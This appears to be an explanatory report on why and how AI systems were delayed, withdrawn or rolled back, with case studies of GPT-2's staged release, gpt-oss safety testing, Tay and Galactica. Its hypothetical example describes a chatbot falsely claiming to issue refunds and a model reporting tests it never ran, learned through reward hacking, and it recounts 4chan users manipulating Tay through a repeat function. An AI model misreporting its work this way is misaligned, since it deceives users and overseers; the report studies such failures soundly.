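# Cases where AI systems were delayed, withdrawn or rolled back, and what made that possible

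## What does it mean to stop an AI system, and when can it be done?

Stopping an AI system can mean anything from postponing a launch to switching off a product that millions of people use. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 about a day after launching it. Other companies have cancelled finished models, replaced a faulty new version with an older one, or halted training partway, and governments have sometimes forced them to. A *stop decision* is a decision to delay, cancel, restrict, withdraw or roll back an AI system, or to pause its training.

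How much a stop achieves, and what it costs, depends heavily on when it comes.

### The stages of development

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes development as a series of stages that overlap and repeat in practice. The order below simplifies how companies actually work.

Before training a model, a company decides what to build and sets aside chips for it. Cancelling at this point saves the full cost of the training run, but that is a fairly small part of the total computing bill. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of models it released. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax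 and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%, though these estimates are very uncertain. The rest of the money went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. A company that cancels just before training has already spent much of that money, though what it learned may help with the next model.

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a great mass of text, images or sound. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model. Engineers save copies of the weights as they go, known as checkpoints, so they can pause and later resume from the last copy with little work lost. A pause still takes time, and the chips sit idle if no other work is ready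 for them. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, or about $137 million a day, although that also pays for serving customers and no single pause would idle all of it. Knowing whether there is a reason to stop is harder than stopping at this stage, because a half-trained model does not yet behave much like the finished product.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase of training, the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns a reward. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) documents a model family in which RL took 17% of total computing, excluding some data generation, and predicts that the share will grow. The model can learn bad habits in this phase, since rewarding work that looks finished also rewards faking it. But a developer who catches the habit can return to an earlier checkpoint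 and change the rewards without losing the expensive pretraining. OpenAI paused its largest RL runs in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

Once a capable model exists, halting its training no longer removes the danger. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) separate limits on training from limits on later refinement and on running the finished model. They argue that if dangerous systems already exist, governments would have to concentrate on how people run them. A thief could also copy the weights from the developer's servers, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

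The next stage is internal use, in which the developer's own staff use the model, increasingly for AI research. The developer controls every account, so cutting access is easy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a pause. After failures that its tests had missed showed up in use, the company suspended access, rebuilt its safeguards and then let staff back in on a limited basis. Such a pause slows research. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted on thezvi, wrote that the company had acted "at expense to internal acceleration".

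Pre-release testing often runs alongside internal use. By this point the developer has paid for the whole model and earned nothing from it, so it is strongly tempted to continue, but no customer depends on the model yet. A company can commit in advance to a *launch-blocking test*, which a system must pass before moving to the next stage. If the system fails, the company can train it further, delay it or cancel it.

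A limited release gives the system to some users, or gives everyone a reduced version. In a *staged release*, the developer plans a series of these steps and studies each one before taking the next, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The developer can stop by not taking the next step. But after a general release, customers build the model into their own products and routines, so withdrawing it costs the developer revenue and disrupts people who had no part in the fault.

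Developers also keep refining models after release and connecting them to new tools, without repeating pretraining, and each update can introduce a new fault. They can easily restore the previous version as long as it is still on the servers and still works with the systems around it. The last stage is retirement, usually when a newer model takes over. By then the developer has already benefited from the old model, and the remaining burden is mostly on users, who have to switch.

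### Kinds of stop

Suppose a company plans to launch a customer-service chatbot in May. Moving the launch to July is a *delay*, and dropping the project is a *cancellation*. Launching the chatbot without the power to issue refunds, or to only a few shops, is a *restriction*. If the company launches in full and then takes the chatbot away from its users, temporarily or permanently, that is a *withdrawal*. Replacing the June version with the May version is a *rollback*. *Retirement*, the planned end of an old version, may involve the same technical step as a withdrawal, but it does not count as a stop decision because no new reason prompted it.

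The EU's AI Act uses some of these words differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "withdrawal" as keeping a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Disabling a system that businesses already have is a "recall". Much of what people ordinarily call withdrawing a chatbot would be a recall under the Act.

Few of these decisions are final. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, collected cases of abandoned AI systems and found that many had come back. Malta halted a video surveillance programme, then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product but kept the rest.

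### Signal, authority and lever

Stopping an AI system requires three things: someone who notices a problem (the *signal*), someone entitled to decide (the *authority*), and a technical means of carrying out the decision (the *lever*). *AI RMF Core* (2023), risk guidance from the US standards agency NIST, similarly calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system, and for people who understand that they are responsible for doing so, in an item that Mondaq reprints.

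Stopping an AI system requires knowing about the problem, having the authority to act and having the technical means to do it. A person or institution can easily have one of these without the others. A junior engineer may see the fault but have no authority to stop the system. A chief executive may want to stop a model but be unable to because copies of it are on thousands of machines. A regulator may have the legal power to stop a model but never hear of it because only the company's own staff use it.

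Several writers on internal use worry about that last gap. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use their strongest models to automate AI research with little outside oversight. They want companies to disclose what those models can do, what staff use them for, and which safeguards and rules apply. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with medicine, where companies must send trial plans to the US drug regulator before testing begins. After a public launch, users and journalists can find a fault and embarrass the company into fixing it, but during internal use the only people who can report one generally work for the company.

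### Hosted and open-weight models

How an AI system can be stopped depends above all on who has the weights. A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer controls or contracts for. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what such a developer can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, and the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy.

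Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. The framework comes partly from Z.ai, which releases open-weight models itself, so the point does not come from opponents of open models. They also describe the benefits of openness, including independent checks on developers' claims and local control over sensitive data. Download sites such as Hugging Face can still remove a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can continue to run it and share it again.

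*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from secrecy to full openness. The right-hand column below adds what can still be stopped at each level.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | Everything, including internal use |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | The next step, and earlier steps if the developer hosts them |
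| Hosted | Use through the developer's own app or website | All outside use |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through code, sometimes with the option of further training | All outside use, customer by customer |
| Downloadable | A copy of the weights | New downloads from its own site, but no existing copy |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | The same as for downloadable models, and others can also try to rebuild the system |

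Staged release doesn't quite fit this list, because it is a timetable as much as a kind of access. GPT-2, for example, began as a staged release and ended up downloadable. Developers also don't always choose the level of access. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to Solaiman.

### The same fault at four stages

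In this example, the invented chatbot tells customers that it has issued a refund when it has not. We assume that computing for the model costs $100 million in total, including $17 million for RL.

Suppose an engineer spots the fault halfway through reinforcement learning, while reading sample conversations. The training process has been rewarding chats that leave the customer satisfied, and a false promise of a refund satisfies customers as well as a real one. The head of the training team can halt the run that afternoon. At worst, the company loses $8.5 million of computing and the weeks spent on the run.

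If nobody reads those samples, the fault may surface in internal use. The company's programmers use the same model for coding help, and one of them discovers that it reported running tests that it never ran. The head of research can cut off access within minutes. The company may have to repeat all $17 million of RL, its projects slow down, and somebody has to recheck the work that colleagues accepted without checking.

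After a general release on the company's own servers, customers find the fault, and a newspaper or consumer-protection agency may then look into it. The decision to stop the chatbot now probably belongs to the chief executive, because it affects sales and contracts. If the fault arrived with last week's update, a rollback might take hours and cost little. If every version has the fault, the company can restrict the chatbot by handing refunds to human staff or withdraw it altogether, but it will owe many refunds in either case.

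Suppose instead that the company published the weights and a thousand other firms run their own copies. More people can notice a problem, but no one can stop all the copies. The company can issue a corrected version, ask download sites to remove the old one and warn everyone it can reach, but each firm decides for itself whether to switch. The developer may even lose less than in the hosted case, because the losses fall on the other firms and their customers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversible release makes everything a developer does beforehand matter more.

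### The limits of the evidence

The known cases of abandoned AI systems are a skewed sample. Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents and controversies and found that only 91 of its 2,109 entries involved a system that its owner had abandoned. In 85% of those, the owner stopped after deployment. Companies may stop projects before deployment more often than this suggests, because a project cancelled during planning harms nobody and makes no news, so it never enters such a database. The count also leaves out systems that their owners later reinstated, so it misses most rollbacks and temporary pauses.

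Chappidi and Singh surveyed people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. The 28 usable replies described 12 abandoned projects, many of which ended before deployment, and five more that respondents thought their organisations should have abandoned. Across these 17 cases, respondents mostly cited technical difficulties, a lack of resources and office politics. Ethical concerns played a part in three of the 17, compared with 81 of the 91 cases in the database. The survey is tiny and its respondents volunteered, so the exact proportions are unreliable, but the contrast suggests that the public record overstates how often ethical concerns stop a system.

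Motives are hard to establish even in well-known cases, because the main source is usually the company that made the decision. OpenAI's account of its 2026 pause is detailed and fairly unflattering, but it also concludes that the episode supports the company's existing approach of releasing models step by step. Sometimes the stated reason does not match the public criticism at all. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation. When Stanford took it down, its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of keeping it running, according to Chappidi and Singh. Both reasons may have been real, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted.

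## Why did OpenAI release GPT-2 in stages, and did it work?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a few opening lines for several paragraphs, often coherently. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model that day, but held back the full version for nine months.

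Outsiders know more about OpenAI's motives for the staged release than about the motives behind most decisions to delay, withdraw or roll back an AI system, because Shevlane, an Oxford doctoral student, happened to be studying how AI researchers share their work. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, including some with OpenAI staff, who appear under pseudonyms.

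### How OpenAI decided

The warning came from OpenAI's own employees, who spent part of 2018 typing prompts into the model and reading its output. A senior employee, "Cameron", recalled people describing it as something like deepfakes for text and being unsure whether that was a problem. Some asked the company not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, then posted the results to colleagues, noting how many tries each had taken. That alarmed more of them. OpenAI could withhold the model simply by not uploading its weights.

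OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages partly because it feared misuse. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". Staff expected much more dangerous models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to the idea that they didn't have to publish everything at once. They also felt rushed, because in January 2019 a Google team had listed writing realistic long articles among the exciting uses of a similar system. OpenAI wanted to raise the dangers before somebody else released such a model in the ordinary way.

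### The four releases

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the three larger versions of GPT-2, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called this decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure". At first, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It began to call the strategy a "staged release" in May, when it updated the post.

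The sizes below count parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights.

| Month in 2019 | Size of model | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper, and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report, and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and the final report |

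Four universities got early access to the larger versions. Cornell studied whether people believe machine-written disinformation, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied extremist uses, Oregon studied bias, and Texas at Austin studied detection. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), each partner received the model under a non-commercial contract, used it through a secure interface, or did both.

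In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change that plan.

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's news stories credible. They gave the model the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article and had it write the rest. In their first study they generated 20 continuations with each of the three larger versions and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two largest versions scored about 75%, which was statistically similar to the score for the real articles.

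Hand-picking hides how bad the typical output is, so in a second study Kreps and McCain used a script to discard obviously broken texts and did not choose among the rest. They combined readers' ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a credibility score out of ten. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Many readers who noticed errors or missing sources explained them away and still called the story plausible. That helps explain why the scores are so close, since bigger models mostly improved on accuracy and readers cared more about believability.

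Going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters added 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the previous step, and OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. That was reasonable in November 2019, because anyone who wanted to write fake news could already download the 774-million version, and the full model would help them only slightly more. But OpenAI itself had released that version in August, while also writing that the evidence so far made it "generally more cautious". The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version released in May. A developer who compares each model only with the last one can end up releasing a much more capable model without any single step seeming large enough to refuse.

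Solaiman and colleagues note that the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best outputs, and a propagandist who selects texts by hand would use those. The first Cornell study is somewhat reassuring, since readers rated the hand-picked stories from the two largest versions about equally.

The Middlebury team collected four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and trained GPT-2 further on each (fine-tuning). They had no good measure of ideology, so they checked which distinctive words each model used and whether its texts clustered by topic. The models picked up each ideology quickly and wrote fairly consistent propaganda. This showed that misuse was feasible, but not that extremists were doing it or would gain much by it.

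OpenAI trained a classifier that identified the full model's text with about 95% accuracy in a test on 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts, but detection would be harder in practice. If one in a hundred posts on a website were machine-written, 10,000 posts would include 100 fakes. A classifier that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 human-written posts. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy also dropped on short texts, and a classifier trained on text generated with one way of choosing words could do little better than chance on text generated with another. In an earlier test with a simpler detector, fine-tuning the model on Amazon reviews cut accuracy to 76%.

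The Middlebury team found that an existing detector could still help investigators, although it missed most of the text from the team's fine-tuned models. It almost never flagged human writing, so if it flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect a language model.

To look for misuse, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but the talk had died down by mid-May. Those people showed little technical skill. Some discussed spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw nobody writing code for either. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with the model. They admit that this method could not detect states or sophisticated criminals, so it provides decent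 evidence about amateurs but almost none about anyone else.

### Did OpenAI really control the release?

Withholding a model achieves little once somebody else publishes an equivalent, so the plan depended on other groups' restraint. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

Several companies also held back their own models. Hugging Face, which was then building a chatbot, said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the risk of fake news was overstated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect. NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights. According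 to Cameron, it did this to avoid bad press.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, specifically to write fake news so that they could study defences against it. Their largest version could spot Grover-written text with 92% accuracy. In May they published the smaller generators, the detectors and the training code, but withheld the largest generator. Other researchers could get it by emailing the lead author, Rowan Zellers, who told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names online. Zellers didn't think the model was dangerous and withheld it mainly to avoid annoying colleagues who did. The team released it in September because comparable models were available by then.

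In June a German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's policy head, Jack Clark, called him and explained how propagandists might use it, but this persuaded him only a little. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, told him that this particular model hardly mattered, but that it was important for AI researchers to learn to respect a colleague who asked for time. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private, though it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

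The next people to copy GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, could not be persuaded to withhold their model. They published the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter copy on 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues say in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience in language modelling and that a single training run cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their copy predicted text slightly less well than the full GPT-2 on most tests, but better than the version OpenAI had just released. They built it by adapting Grover's code, so the Grover team's partial release helped undermine its own decision to withhold its largest model. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that was also easier to steer towards a chosen subject.

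Google's cloud-computing programme gave Leahy and the Brown students free use of its chips, and also supported the Grover and Salesforce teams. One of the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off how easily its chips could train such models, but asked the pair to publish quietly.

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that it kept a comparable model out of malicious hands for about four to seven months. That seems fair, and it means the final stage had little practical effect, because for about the last ten weeks anyone could download a roughly equivalent model elsewhere. If a partner had discovered an alarming use in October, OpenAI could have cancelled its own upload, but that would have changed very little. OpenAI said it kept to the schedule to give other developers a test case of a full staged release.

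### Hype, open research and the case for a norm

Many researchers saw the February announcement as advertising. Calling GPT-2 dangerously new also promoted it as new, and OpenAI was raising outside money that year. The company had also briefed journalists before most scientists could see the work. One researcher asked sarcastically whether GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard prediction test by only 0.8 points.

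The objection about access has held up better. Researchers who wanted to find GPT-2's weaknesses, or defences against it, had to wait for the public releases. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the fast.ai site, sets out a case for full release but takes no position on whether OpenAI had been wrong. Zellers went further and told Shevlane that not releasing was the greatest danger, because defenders would have nothing to study. That is too strong, since a detector helps only if websites run it and readers care about the answer. But the secrecy did backfire. After OpenAI offered Zellers's colleagues a restricted demo, without the weights or the largest version, they decided to build their own model. The Brown students had also started out wanting to study GPT-2.

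A wider and more independent access scheme might have removed some of that motive. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets a model early. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would shut them out next time.

OpenAI's defenders cared less about GPT-2 itself than about how AI developers publish in general. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research can only be sustained if developers weigh how people might misuse what they publish. A fairly harmless model was the right one to practise on, in this view, because a mistake would do little damage. Some later decisions are consistent with this norm. In early 2020 Google kept back the weights of a large chatbot, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft kept back a 17-billion-parameter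 model. Cameron attributed Microsoft's decision to the same worries about machine-written text. But companies also have commercial reasons to keep their models, and Shevlane could not get interviews with the teams involved. The norm also did not reach everyone, since a university has much less power to stop two students from publishing than a company has over its employees.

Practising staged release on a harmless model has a drawback if the feared harm doesn't appear. Clark later wrote about the problem with using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes on his blog. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

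### From published weights to hosted access

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, differently. The model, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights private and from June let selected customers use the model over the internet. Its staff could vet developers, scan inputs and outputs, and cut off anyone who broke the rules. The company could therefore allow some uses, refuse others and reverse those decisions later, whereas with GPT-2 it could only choose whether to publish each version.

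Hosting GPT-3 also eased the dispute over access, since academics could experiment on the model without holding a copy that might leak. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that hosting the model took care of "some unfinished business from GPT-2". Safety was not the only factor. The service began as an internal research tool, staff noticed that it might make a good product, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion the year before. Shevlane is careful not to claim that OpenAI chose hosting to prevent misuse.

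Hosting worked partly because GPT-3 was expensive to copy. Leahy, who now thought that researchers urgently needed to study such models, helped lead a volunteer group trying to build an open version. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the group had built a model with 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it introduced in 2026, in the same way, by keeping the weights and choosing the users.

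### Why OpenAI hesitated again in 2025

Nobody can recall published weights, because a downloaded copy works without contact with the developer. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, including in ways that undo its safety training, and releasing a corrected version does not change existing copies. A licence does little to control how people use the model. OpenAI's licence for GPT-2 asked people to use it "responsibly", and Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce that licence.

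Withholding weights doesn't keep a model out of reach permanently either, because training gets cheaper. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for about $20, according to another post by Willison.

In 2025 OpenAI again had to decide whether to publish a model's weights. In remarks that Willison reproduces, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on releasing weights, though not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI then planned to release an open-weight model in June but postponed it twice.

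OpenAI did not publicly link the first postponement to safety. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* (2025) reported that Altman attributed it to something "unexpected and quite amazing". The second postponement came on 11 July, days before the new launch date. Altman wrote that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes his colleague Aidan Clark saying more bluntly that "This one can't be deprecated." Altman gave no new launch date.

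The delay lasted about three weeks. On 5 August, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company first tested the larger model as released against its own capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its rules require stronger safeguards. The model stayed below the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, in cyberattacks and in AI self-improvement. That might have been enough for a hosted model, but an attacker can retrain a model with open weights. OpenAI therefore also tried to make the model as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might.

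*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test how dangerous it could become. For biology, the researchers gathered tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them, with access to a web browser. For cyberattacks, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, which was below the High threshold in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. Outside experts reviewed the method, according to heise's *OpenAI publishes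 new open models*.

These tests address the problem far more directly than anything OpenAI did with GPT-2, when it released smaller versions and watched forums for trouble. But the comparison of gpt-oss with other open models has the same weakness as the Cornell comparison. OpenAI found that some open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests, so releasing another would add little. The next developer can make the same argument and count gpt-oss among the existing models.

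The comparison with a fixed threshold doesn't slide this way, but it can go out of date. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reported that Eric Wallace, who led the study, described the result as a rough "upper bound" on the harm attackers could do. That bound applies to a skilled team using the methods of mid-2025. People will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods exist, and OpenAI won't be able to update those copies.

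## Why were Tay and Galactica taken down within days?

Microsoft and Meta each released a system to the public and learned about its faults from the people who tried it, whereas OpenAI decided how to release GPT-2 before outsiders had used it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after about 16 hours in March 2016. Meta closed its demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, on its third day in November 2022.

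### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. According to *New York Times* reporting quoted by Santa Clara University, millions of young people there messaged it every day, many after a break-up or a lost job. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft Research, later wrote that this success made his colleagues wonder whether such a chatbot would work in a very different culture.

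Tay imitated an American teenager. As IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) explains, Microsoft trained it on anonymised public data and some lines by professional comedians, then let it pick up more language from the people who talked to it. Strangers could therefore change what Tay later posted to other people.

Tay sent its first tweet at 8:14 am US Eastern time on Wednesday 23 March. According to the timeline in Know Your Meme's *Tay AI*, someone posted about it at around 2 pm on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and users there began sharing screenshots of the worst replies they could get. The easiest way to get them was to use a function that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to. But Tay also reused what it had picked up. When one user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's reply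 mentioned Hitler. When another asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "it was made up".

Before taking Tay offline, Microsoft tried deleting offensive tweets. Its staff may also have started steering the replies, which would explain why Tay sent several people almost identical lines in favour of gender equality. Microsoft took Tay offline at about midnight. By then Tay had sent some 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, far too many for anyone to read before they went out.

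### What Microsoft had missed

Microsoft at first blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On 25 March Lee apologised. He wrote that the team had built in filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay, but had made a "critical oversight" about this particular attack. He did not explain what the oversight was.

Tay gave stock answers about some sensitive subjects, such as Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, so Fortune (2016) probably went too far in reporting that Microsoft had apparently not filtered specific terms at all. Microsoft had evidently thought about which topics might cause trouble but had left out some very obvious ones.

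The AI analyst Azeem Azhar said that Microsoft could have drawn up a blacklist of words and had staff check Tay's replies for the first few days. Tay was sending 100 tweets a minute, so Microsoft would have had to slow it down drastically or give it to far fewer people, but either would have been reasonable for an experiment. Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of online abuse, argued that anything that learns to talk on Twitter will learn abuse, and that Microsoft should have planned for it. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky, 2017) argues more generally that developers whose software keeps learning from the public owe more care than developers of ordinary software.

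The critics had the stronger argument. The 4chan campaign was real, but Tay could misbehave without it. In MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), the reporter teased Tay about pop music and got back a remark about rape. XiaoIce was also a poor guide to how Tay would fare. The XiaoIce users in the *New York Times* account were looking for company, whereas many of Tay's users were performing for an audience and wanted shocking replies.

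### Tay's accidental return

A week later, at about 8 am GMT on 30 March, a Microsoft researcher who was testing Tay accidentally reconnected it to Twitter, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Malfunctioning Chatbot Briefly Returns To Twitter*. The chatbot got stuck replying to itself and several other accounts, repeatedly telling them that they were too fast and should take a rest. It sent 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. Fortune (2016) reported that it flooded the feeds of more than 200,000 followers.

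Microsoft disconnected Tay again and made the account private. The company could switch Tay off within minutes, but during that first week it had no safeguard to stop one employee from switching the chatbot back on. Microsoft never relaunched Tay. In December 2016 it released Zo, a more cautious chatbot that avoided politics and religion and left the conversation if a user persisted.

### What Galactica was for

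Galactica was a more serious project than Tay. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues report in *Galactica* (2022) that they trained the model on 106 billion tokens (fragments of text), 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers. Other large language models of the time learned mostly from unsorted web pages. Meta's researchers wanted to know whether a smaller, carefully chosen collection would work better for science.

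Galactica outperformed other models on some tests. When the researchers tested its knowledge of equations, it got 68.2% right, compared with 49.0% for the latest version of GPT-3. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, against 8.8% for a much larger Google model. These were strong results for 2022, but scientists can't rely on a reference work that gets almost a third of its equations wrong.

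Besides advertising Galactica's test scores, Meta said the model could summarise papers, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles and scientific code, according to Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch*. Taylor and colleagues predicted that language models would become the next way people access scientific knowledge, but they also mentioned the risk of "hallucination", in which a model blends pieces of information into something false.

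The citations were especially prone to this. In the training text, the researchers had put special markers around each reference, often with the cited paper's title between them. Galactica learned to fill in a likely title wherever a reference belonged, without looking anything up, so the paper it cited might not exist. Ross Taylor, who led the research, gave another reason in an interview with Lambert, *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. For the demo, his team had raised the "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words. This improved the prose but made the citations less accurate.

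### The demo and its critics

Scientists noticed Galactica's errors almost at once. Vice reported that it cited papers that did not exist and credited them to real researchers. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried it and found that its answers were wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". He argued that Galactica could imitate the style of a scientific paper without doing any science, and that readers would find it hard to tell the difference. He feared "an era of deep scientific fakes".

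Other critics complained that Galactica returned nothing for searches such as "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS". Taylor confirmed to Lambert that his team had installed a list of blocked words to prevent offensive output, and that the list itself caused offence. Microsoft's critics had asked for such a list, but a crude one was little use in a tool for scientists because it blocked subjects that some of them study, such as AIDS.

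Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted that people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Some users had misused it, though Black had asked it for scientific content. Taylor recalled people asking for joke articles, including a theorem on finding a girlfriend, and journalists testing the model on subjects it was never meant to cover.

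Taylor has been more self-critical than LeCun. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, he wrote that his team of eight was overstretched and had released a base model "without checks". A base model has been pretrained but has not had the later training that teaches it to follow instructions and refuse bad requests. The team knew what criticism to expect but took the risk to see what scientists would ask.

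Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, supported the project but not the way Meta launched it. In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, he argued that Meta should have assessed the demo first and tried it with a limited group, and he asked critics to be less vitriolic. A small trial would have given Taylor's team much of the information it wanted. Some scientists would still have found the false citations, but they would have reported them to Meta instead of posting about them on Twitter.

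### Who closed the demo, and why?

Meta staff have given different reasons for taking Galactica down. At the time, the company wrote that it had "paused the demo for now" and appreciated the feedback. Two months later, LeCun said that the Galactica team alone had decided to take it down, to protect its own mental health, without interference from management or the public relations department, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"*. A year after the launch, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president for AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Meta had closed the demo so that people would not be misled into relying on it.

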